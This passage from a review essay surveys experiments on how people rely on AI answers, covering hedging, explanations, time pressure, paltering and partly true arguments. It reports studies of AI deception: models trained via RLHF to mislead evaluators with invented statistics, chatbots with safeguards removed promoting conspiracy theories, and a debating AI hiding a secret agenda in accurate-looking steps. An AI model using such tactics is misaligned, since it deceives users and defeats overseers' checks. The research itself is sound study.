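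The researchers then changed the wording to signal low, medium or high certainty. When the wording matched the model's probability, people were better at judging the overall accuracy of the answers and at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The improvement came from making the wording informative, rather than from hedging itself. By the odds formula, "I am sure" is evidence that an answer is right only if a model writes it more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues could adjust the wording because the models' probabilities were already fairly informative. If a model assigns a high probability to a false answer, matching the wording to that probability wouldn't help, because the answer would still sound confident.

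*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI. First-person hedges, like the one in the title, made people less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate overall. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People seem to have become more accurate because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. A model that hedged every answer might lose this benefit if people also rejected more of its right answers or stopped noticing the hedges.

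### Explanations

An explanation could help people judge an answer by giving them reasoning to check, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. Si and colleagues found evidence of both in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), which used an early version of ChatGPT. Eighty crowd workers judged whether claims were true, using either AI explanations or search results. Those who read explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the AI when its explanation was wrong. Average accuracy can hide this problem because the benefit of good explanations offsets the harm from bad ones.

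In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines before and after receiving feedback from an AI. Some of the feedback only classified the headline as true or false, while some also gave reasons. A wrong verdict increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it came alone.

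However, people found logically invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the deception. This fits Mercier's view that people evaluate arguments and don't just defer to their source. But a logically valid explanation can still start from a false premise, and a reader who doesn't know the facts is unlikely to notice.

These results seem to conflict with the puzzle studies, where people usually followed wrong answers even though the rationale had to contain a mistake. Perhaps people didn't look hard for the mistake because the wrong answer to a reflection puzzle matches their first thought, or perhaps many skipped the rationale and copied the number. Shaw and Nave always included a rationale with the chatbot's answer, so their studies can't distinguish these possibilities. A comparison with a chatbot that gave only the number would show whether the rationale made wrong answers more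 persuasive or helped some people catch them.

Misleading explanations can also reduce people's performance even when the AI's suggestion is correct, as they did in a 2024 study by Spitzer and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues.

### When following the AI is sensible

One objection to these experiments is that people had good reason to follow the AI. Chatbots are often right, and nobody told Shaw and Nave's participants that this one had instructions to mislead them half the time. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave told The Capitol Forum that surrendering makes sense when the AI is right.

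Their own data show how good the AI has to be. If p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, people in the first study did better with it than without it when

71.0·p + 31.5·(1 − p) > 45.8

This holds whenever p is above about 0.36, assuming people would use a better or worse chatbot in the same way. So a chatbot that was right only half the time raised people's average score, even though they followed most of its wrong answers. The threshold was higher for the paid group in the third study, about 0.53, because they were better at solving puzzles on their own.

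Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and they may have assumed from their experience with chatbots that an AI would correctly give the colour of a turtle in a film. Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong shows that deference led to mistakes, but not that it was unreasonable given what people knew. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would be just as unwilling to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

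The objection applies less to the puzzle studies in one respect, because people had everything they needed to check the answer. A good track record is a weaker reason to accept the answer of 10 cents when one addition shows it is wrong. But the check is easy only for someone who thinks of it, and people who weren't paid for correct answers had little reason to look for a way to check.

Giving people feedback addresses the objection more directly, since it lets them discover that the AI is unreliable. People who received feedback and payment still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they asked for. This suggests that the rational explanation is incomplete. But each person saw only seven puzzles and didn't consult the chatbot on all of them, so someone who began with a high opinion of chatbots could reasonably still trust this one after two or three answers.

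People may also have formed their prior opinion of an AI on a different kind of task. Lack and colleagues warn that people take an AI's success in one area as evidence of competence in others. This is often a fair guess about a human adviser, because many human abilities carry over between tasks. It is less safe with a model that can write good code and still invent details about a film. Shaw said in the Capitol Forum call that people similarly start by delegating tasks that AI does well, then gradually rely on it for others without noticing that its accuracy has changed.

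A more decisive experiment would tell people how often the AI is right on the task, vary that figure between groups, and pay for accuracy. People who defer for good reasons would check more often as the stated figure fell, and those told that the AI was right half the time would have little reason to accept its answer to an easily checked puzzle. Liu and colleagues' quiz came closest, since it warned people that their partner's advice might not help. People taking the quiz followed Claude's wrong answers 40% of the time, half the rate in Shaw and Nave's first study. The tasks were too different to tell how much of the gap was due to the warning.

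## Experiments that change how much time people have

A 30-second deadline did not make Shaw and Nave's participants follow a chatbot's wrong answers more often, although research on distraction suggests it should have. In other experiments, time pressure has increased people's reliance on AI, reduced it or barely changed it. The results differ partly because the researchers created time pressure in different ways.

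### Ways of being short of time

Some researchers set a deadline for each question, so people can't save time on easy questions to spend on hard ones. Others limit the whole task, which leaves people to decide what to read closely and what to skip. In a live conversation there may be no deadline, but people can feel they should answer because a partner is waiting. The order of events also matters, because someone who sees the AI's answer before forming a view has had no time to think independently, however long they have afterwards.

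*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives the usual reason to expect that hurried people will defer more to AI. When a task takes more thought than people can give it, they may accept a model's output without checking. This reasoning assumes that accepting the output is the easiest option. For someone who has already settled on an answer, keeping that answer is even easier, so a deadline could make that person ignore the AI.

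### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too little tumour DNA. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely.

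Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, not a language model. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the tumour content that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. A reversal meant that someone's first estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the person's second estimate was wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 assessments, the AI was right and the person's estimate went from wrong to right.

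The 7% figure understates how often people gave in to bad advice, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the person was wrong from the start. But the AI may not have caused every reversal, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different figures, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

When reversals did happen, the final estimates were further from the truth with the countdown, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. However, each average comes from only 19 assessments, and these varied a lot. If we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference is

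√(17.4²/19 + 20.7²/19) ≈ 6.2 points

so a gap of 8.4 points could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that people gave the AI's estimates more weight when they were in a hurry.

### Measuring the weight of advice

Researchers often measure how far advice moves a numerical estimate. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

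Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist had stayed at 40% and 1 if they had adopted the AI's 60%. Moving away from the advice, to 35%, would give −0.25.

Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. This also gives 0.5 in the first example, but it ignores direction, so the pathologist who moved away from the advice would score 5 / (5 + 25) ≈ 0.17, as if they had moved slightly towards it.

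On this measure, the average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). This small increase would cause few extra reversals. If someone's first estimate is 35% and the AI's is 15%, a weight of 0.48 gives a final estimate of 25.4%, and a weight of 0.54 gives 24.2%, which is below the 25% threshold. But if the two estimates are 60% and 40%, the final estimate stays far above the threshold with either weight.

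Giving the AI more weight may also have been sensible. When people worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3, so they had reason to trust their own estimates less. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The AI reduced errors by about 1.8 points when people had time and 3.1 when they didn't, although the difference between these improvements could be due to chance.

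An average weight of advice does not measure how well people tell good estimates from bad ones. People could reach 0.54 by moving about halfway towards every estimate, or by adopting the good ones and ignoring many of the bad ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that people gave less weight to AI estimates that were worse than their own, but still moved towards them.

### Who answers first

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results if the aid was highly reliable and worsened them if it wasn't.

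The formula for a judge's accuracy on two-choice questions shows how this can happen. If time pressure raises the acceptance of right answers by Δa and of wrong answers by Δb, accuracy changes by

p·Δa − (1 − p)·Δb

where p is again the share of questions on which the AI is right. Say that pressure makes people accept 15 points more of the right answers and 30 points more of the wrong ones. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, their accuracy rises by about 13 points even though their discrimination has got worse. With one that is right 60% of the time, it falls by 3 points.

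Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether the order of events matters. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, and some saw timers, including one for a suggested 60 seconds per alien. They could ignore that suggestion, so the timers made people feel hurried without giving them less time.

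| Help from the AI | Average score without timers | Average score with timers | Followed poor advice without timers | Followed poor advice with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| AI's answer shown at the start | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

The best medicine scored 1 and the inferior one 0.5. When the AI's answer appeared at the start, the timers cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, and people followed poor advice much more often. The increase was smaller among people who had to give their own answer first. As with the pathologists, the AI was more useful to people in a hurry, since seeing its answer at the start added 0.11 points without timers and 0.23 with them. The researchers did not measure how often people followed the best recommendations, so we can't tell whether the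 timers made people worse at telling good advice from bad or made them accept more advice of every kind.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers had no clear effect on how often people followed poor advice, apparently because those who had worked with timers kept up the faster pace without them. If this happens outside the laboratory, people who learn to use an AI under deadlines may keep checking its advice quickly even when they have more time.

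Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people can also become more likely to follow an AI when they have more time to decide after seeing its suggestion. Participants gave an answer before seeing the suggestion and made a final decision afterwards. The effect of having less time before the first answer depended on the task.

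One explanation for both sets of results is that people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer they have first. This resembles anchoring, in which people start from an initial figure and don't adjust it enough. Time pressure would then make people defer to the AI more when its answer comes first and less when their own does. Swaroop's participants who answered first don't fit this neatly, since they also followed poor advice somewhat more often with timers. But the timers rushed their first answers too, which may have left them less sure of those answers.

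In conversations with chatbots, this might make people under a deadline more deferential when they ask about an unfamiliar subject, because they get the AI's answer first. But if they are defending a long-held opinion, they already have an answer, so the deadline might make them harder to persuade, even if the AI is right.

### Essays written with a chatbot

Most of these studies used simple recommendations from older kinds of AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested a chatbot based on GPT-4o in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the water, and participants had to decide whether to accept its offer to deal with the contamination in return for dropping lawsuits. They had seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay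 explaining their decision. They could use the chatbot throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on the sources' trustworthiness, and lost points for mistakes such as made-up facts. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot only at the beginning averaged 3.80, those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, and those without it averaged 2.75. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and people who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays. The extra 20 minutes helped them a lot but did little for people who had the chatbot from the start.

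People given more time don't necessarily use it to examine the evidence. Even with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of what the documents said than people who never had it. People who got it only for the last 10 minutes wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people without it, and made about as many valid arguments. Participants rated their own critical thinking nearly the same in all groups, so they may not have noticed these effects.

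In tests before the experiment, Zhi and colleagues found no cases of the chatbot misrepresenting the documents. The study therefore measures how well people reasoned with a mostly accurate assistant, not whether they would have caught a bad argument. Still, someone who remembers little of the documents has less to check a false claim against.

### Evaluators with three minutes

Time limits also affect how AI companies train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If hurried evaluators approve of arguments that merely look right, training could reward the model for making them.

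Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small, now old models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model using judgements of similar arguments and another using the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For the programming model, training used an automatic test instead of human judgements.

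| Task | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved of their outputs more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing between the two answers. One trained model defended a wrong answer about scientific publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

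The evaluators don't seem to have become lazier after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards. But an average passage would take more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, since it had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument and whatever parts of the passage they could find. Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit on a given task, so the results can't show how many mistakes more time would have prevented.

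Later work has cast doubt on the claim that ordinary training caused the problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The model that predicted approval did not see the passages. Neither this model nor the one being trained could learn much about which answers were right, so training could reward little except persuasive wording.

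When Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on chatbot users' preferences with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluations. Their results weaken the evidence that standard RLHF produces misleading models, but a coding error does not explain why people who had three minutes accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers.

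### Better judgement or less agreement

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that extra time can help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than only making them more sceptical of both. The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, using information such as absences and past failures. The participants then made 36 predictions with an AI's prediction on the screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases where they expected participants to know enough to spot the error.

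With 10 seconds, people rejected 48% of these planted errors, and with 25 seconds they rejected 67%. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had. So extra time made people reject more errors without making them disagree more in general. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points for each extra second.

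People were much worse at catching the AI's own mistakes. It was wrong in seven of the other 28 cases, or 25%. People disagreed with it in only 10% of those cases, so they caught at most 40% of its mistakes, and extra time did not noticeably raise the disagreement rate. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Other ways of dividing the time produced about the same overall accuracy.

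Shaw and Nave's deadline result supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. Together, the two studies suggest that extra time improves discrimination when people already know enough to find the error. Someone who doesn't know how steel behaves in a fire would benefit from more time mainly if they used it to look that up.

None of these experiments varied how much time a listener has in a live argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closest with their slowed AI, but its messages were also shorter. A direct test would keep the messages the same, randomly assign the AI to defend right or wrong answers, and give people 30 seconds, five minutes or as long as they liked before each reply. It would also need to vary whether people could search the web and whether they had first written down their own answer.

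## Experiments with partly true arguments

The argument about jet fuel and steel would be easier to answer if the AI had also claimed that steel keeps its full strength until it melts, because a person could disprove that with one search. Without that claim, they have to grant that the temperatures are right, find the faulty inference, and show that the conclusion depends on it.

Each step can go wrong. Someone who disputes the temperatures out of general suspicion will lose that point, and may then seem less believable on everything else. Finding a real mistake, such as the wrong date for a study, achieves little if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Sometimes nobody can find the faulty step in the argument, which has been a problem in research on debates between AIs.

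True statements can also make a false one easier to believe. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) describes two experiments, on sustainable living and genetically modified crops. People believed a false claim more when it followed a true one, even if the two were logically unrelated. When the false claim came first, they believed the whole message less. The proposed explanation is that a true opening makes the source seem credible.

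*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* describes a similar effect across many messages. People whose news feeds contained mostly true headlines made more mistakes on the few false ones, and made them faster. When the feeds were mostly false, people made more mistakes on the true headlines. It is reasonable to expect a usually accurate source to be right, but this expectation makes people less careful about the occasional error.

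### Four forms

A partly true argument can mislead in at least four ways. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes a used car that can illustrate all four. The car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5°F (about −21°C), but twice in the past year it would not start and a mechanic had to fix it. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. The last reply below is based on one in the paper's experiments, and the others are invented.

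| Form | Seller's reply | What the buyer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim among true ones | "It drives smoothly, it started at −5°F last week, and it has never needed a mechanic." | Find the false claim and disprove it |
| True claims selected one-sidedly | A long list of things that work, without the two breakdowns | Find out what the list leaves out |
| True claims with a wrong inference | "It failed to start twice, but it started at −5°F last week, so the fault is gone." | Show that one good start doesn't prove this |
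| A true claim framed to suggest a false one (paltering) | "It started with no problems just last week, at −5°F." | Notice that this doesn't answer the question, and ask again |

The forms overlap. The steel argument contains a wrong inference and omits the fact that would expose it. Paltering usually involves selection too, but the speaker steers the listener towards a particular false belief without stating it, and can later insist that every word was true.

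Checking the stated facts one by one would expose only the first reply. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes this limit in such methods. A claim can be logically sound and still mislead because readers infer more than the premises support, and splitting an argument into separate claims can lose what they imply together. Automated checks do better with arithmetic. One system in the survey, VeriFin, compared financial claims with filed data and accepted none of 600 incorrect ones, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

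### What a few checks can find

Even an outright false claim is easy to miss if people can check only a few claims. Suppose an argument makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and a reader picks three at random to look up. The reader has a 30% chance of picking the false one. To raise that to 90%, the reader would have to check nine claims. In the political experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation. If only one of those were false, three random checks would find it about 8% of the time.

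Readers can do better than chance by checking claims that look doubtful or that the conclusion depends on. They will do worse than chance if the false claim looks ordinary and they check surprising but true claims instead.

A second calculation shows why an AI that is usually right can still produce many flawed arguments. If each of ten claims has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are true is

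0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So about two out of three such arguments contain at least one false claim. This matters most when the conclusion depends on every claim, as in a chain of deductions. If the claims are ten separate reasons for the same conclusion, one being false may not weaken the argument much.

An AI's mistakes tend to cluster, so its claims are often not independent. A model that has invented a document may also invent its author, date and contents, and a model that knows little about a subject will probably get several things wrong. Suppose its claims are right 98% of the time on half of all subjects and 82% of the time on the other half. The average is still 90%, but the chance that all ten claims are true rises to about 48%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer arguments. Readers also learn more from checking a single claim. If a randomly chosen claim is false, the odds are nine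 to one that the AI is weak on that subject, which gives the reader reason to doubt the other claims too.

Dependence between claims can also lower the share of arguments that are entirely true. If every argument contained exactly one false claim in ten, as in the first example, each claim would still be 90% reliable, but no argument would be entirely true.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

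People may not need to check an AI's arguments if false ones are less convincing than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. An AI then argued for or against the theory, at random, and participants rated their confidence again. They typically sent four or five messages, and the median conversation lasted five to ten minutes, depending on the experiment. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

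In the first experiment, the AI was a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The second used the ordinary version, and the third used it with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four newer models. The instructions explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Experiment and model | Change in confidence when AI argued for the theory | Change when AI argued against it | False share of claims supporting the theory |
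|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the AI was free to lie, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive than arguing against it. GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs about equally in both directions, while Claude was more persuasive when promoting theories and Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against them. These results compare beliefs before and after the conversation, because there was no control group that chatted about something unrelated. In earlier studies with the same design, such a chat changed people's beliefs very little.

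The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading AI more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while the AI arguing against the theories more often persuaded people to reject one almost completely.

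People in the first two experiments also rated the misleading AI more highly. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the AI that argued against their theory. They also rated its arguments stronger and its manner less adversarial, and judged the two AIs about equally unbiased. This fits the political experiments, in which listeners barely noticed inaccurate claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that the case for a conspiracy may seem more informative because it is more surprising. The misleading AI also agreed with people who had chosen a theory they found partly credible, while the other AI challenged their judgment. But the preference may not extend to newer models, because the AI that argued against the theories had the higher combined rating across all four experiments.

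Other researchers have found that truth does have an advantage. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes four experiments in which people or GPT-3.5 wrote messages based on either true or false information. Readers found the truthful messages more persuasive, and the false ones often made them believe the claim less. But the experiments used single messages, and GPT-3.5 is a much weaker model than any that Costello and colleagues used. A more capable model that can answer questions may be better at arguing for a false claim.

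Correction reversed the effect. People who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second AI that had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, their confidence in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before they talked to either AI. One person in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

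Outside an experiment, people who have been misled rarely get a point-by-point correction within minutes, let alone a warning from whoever misled them. Costello and colleagues always gave people both, so they can't tell how much the warning would have achieved without the correction.

People were also more cautious about what they would repeat in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people likely to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After the AI argued for a theory, that proportion rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and did not clearly change with Gemini.

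### How far accurate claims can mislead

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect in favour of conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed its effect against them. Part of the reason is that in 14.8% of conversations the AI did not make the case it was supposed to make. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and people in these conversations became 14.4 points less confident. If c is the average change in the other conversations, then

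0.852·c − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6

which gives c ≈ 8. So when the AI did argue for a theory using mostly accurate claims, it still moved people by about 8 points. Costello and colleagues put this at 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had when it was free to invent evidence. The comparison may flatter the accurate AI, because it probably refused most often when a theory had little true evidence in its favour.

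Some of these 8 points may be due to false claims, which still made up 5.9% of the supporting claims. But persuasion doesn't seem to require them. In each of the first three experiments, the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate still moved people towards the theories, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance or assign the level of accuracy at random, so it can't show exactly how much the false claims added.

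Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. An AI restricted to local truth can still pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two facts side by side so that they seem connected. The odds formula shows why listeners should discount facts that an advocate has selected. A strange coincidence is good evidence for a conspiracy only if such coincidences would be harder to find had there been no conspiracy. Someone who can search everything ever written about a famous event will find a few whether or not there was a conspiracy, so t/f is close to 1. A listener who treats the coincidence as if they had come across it by chance will give it too much weight.

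The instruction to be accurate therefore offers partial protection, and someone who wants to mislead people can leave it out. Protection built into the model is harder to avoid. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, while the other three models tried in at least 88%. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations, and people's confidence fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its supporting claims were false.

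### Paltering in a negotiation

The accurate AI's tactics resemble paltering. Rogers and colleagues distinguish paltering from lying by omission, in which someone merely fails to correct another person's mistake.

To compare paltering with lying, Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each sell an imaginary piece of land, face to face, to a buyer secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The students knew the buyer's firm built housing, and they asked whether it would use this land commercially. The buyer always planned to, but gave one of three answers.

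| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| A palter, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before" | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter misled nearly as many people as the lie, although it left the question unanswered. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth, and then their trust fell sharply if the buyer had lied or paltered. They rarely noticed the paltering during the conversation, even though they had asked a direct question and had money at stake.

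The experiment was small, and the buyers had rehearsed their answers. Francesca Gino co-authored the paper, and questions about data in some of Gino's other papers led colleagues to publish who had collected the data for their joint work. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors state that Gino did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth did not know. The three say that Gino was involved only in collecting a survey of 184 executives, 52% of whom said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations.

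People usually palter deliberately, but an AI could produce the same kind of answer without intending to deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback made AI assistants more prone to paltering.

### Accurate news and vaccine intentions

A misleading but accurate statement may do less damage per reader than a false one and still do more damage overall, because it can reach far more people. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated this for news about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in a 2024 paper in *Science*. As MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains, they first showed people headlines from 130 stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They then used ratings from other people and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed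 vaccine links from the first three months of the vaccine rollout. A link's total effect depends on both its reach and its persuasiveness:

total effect = number of views × effect per view

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced vaccination intentions the most per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, or about 8 million. One mainstream headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination received 54.9 million views. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article. Allen and colleagues estimated that, in total, unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccines reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did.

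Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) estimates that unflagged stories reduced vaccination by 2.3 percentage points, or roughly three million people who might otherwise have been vaccinated. This is a rough extrapolation from what survey participants said they intended to do after reading a headline. The unflagged stories were all the sceptical ones that fact-checkers hadn't flagged, and some may be inaccurate. Someone who becomes less willing to be vaccinated after reading about a real risk hasn't necessarily been misled. The study measured intentions, so it can't show how many readers came to believe something false, such as that the vaccine had killed the doctor.

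Even so, the study shows why removing false statements from a misleading message can leave most of its influence in place. Allen gives Penn Engineering another example from the 2020 US election, a widely read story about nine discarded military ballots, seven of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline did not mention how few ballots there were.

### When every step passes inspection

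Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that an AI debating another AI can convey additional messages even if each of its statements is accurate enough to pass inspection. In their example, an AI debating whether a bridge is unsafe could prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, even though nobody had asked it to settle whether maintenance had been neglected.

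Their proof uses an existing debate protocol in which one AI, A, works through a computation of T steps. At each step, A reports the probability that the next result will be 1. A second AI, B, makes its own estimate and can challenge a report that differs too much, in which case a verifier checks that one step. An honest A reports its best estimate. A with a hidden agenda reports

best estimate + Δ·Q

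where Q is +1 if a hidden hypothesis is true and −1 if it is false, and Δ is a small number. In the bridge example, the hypothesis would be that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

B accepts any report within 1/(2d) of its own estimate, where d is at least 150 and is larger if small errors in the steps have more effect on the final answer. If the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would be with perfectly accurate reports. But over T steps, the information about Q in the verifier's record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record contains nearly all the information there is about Q. When d is 150, Δ can be at most about 0.0004, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, so this leak is a concern mainly for very long computations.

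The result on leakage assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and that the verifier doesn't already know Q. It also requires the debate to tolerate small errors in individual steps. A debater would have less room to shift anything if it were reporting facts with only one acceptable answer.

The theorem concerns the information in a transcript, and Holland and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the hint or draw a false conclusion from it. In their model, the shifts reveal the truth about Q to anyone who can decode them. They worry about interpretation partly because of other work, such as *Lying with Truths* (2026), in which selected truthful fragments mislead AI readers. The proof supports only the narrower point that an AI can still communicate other information when each statement has been checked for accuracy and the verdict is right.

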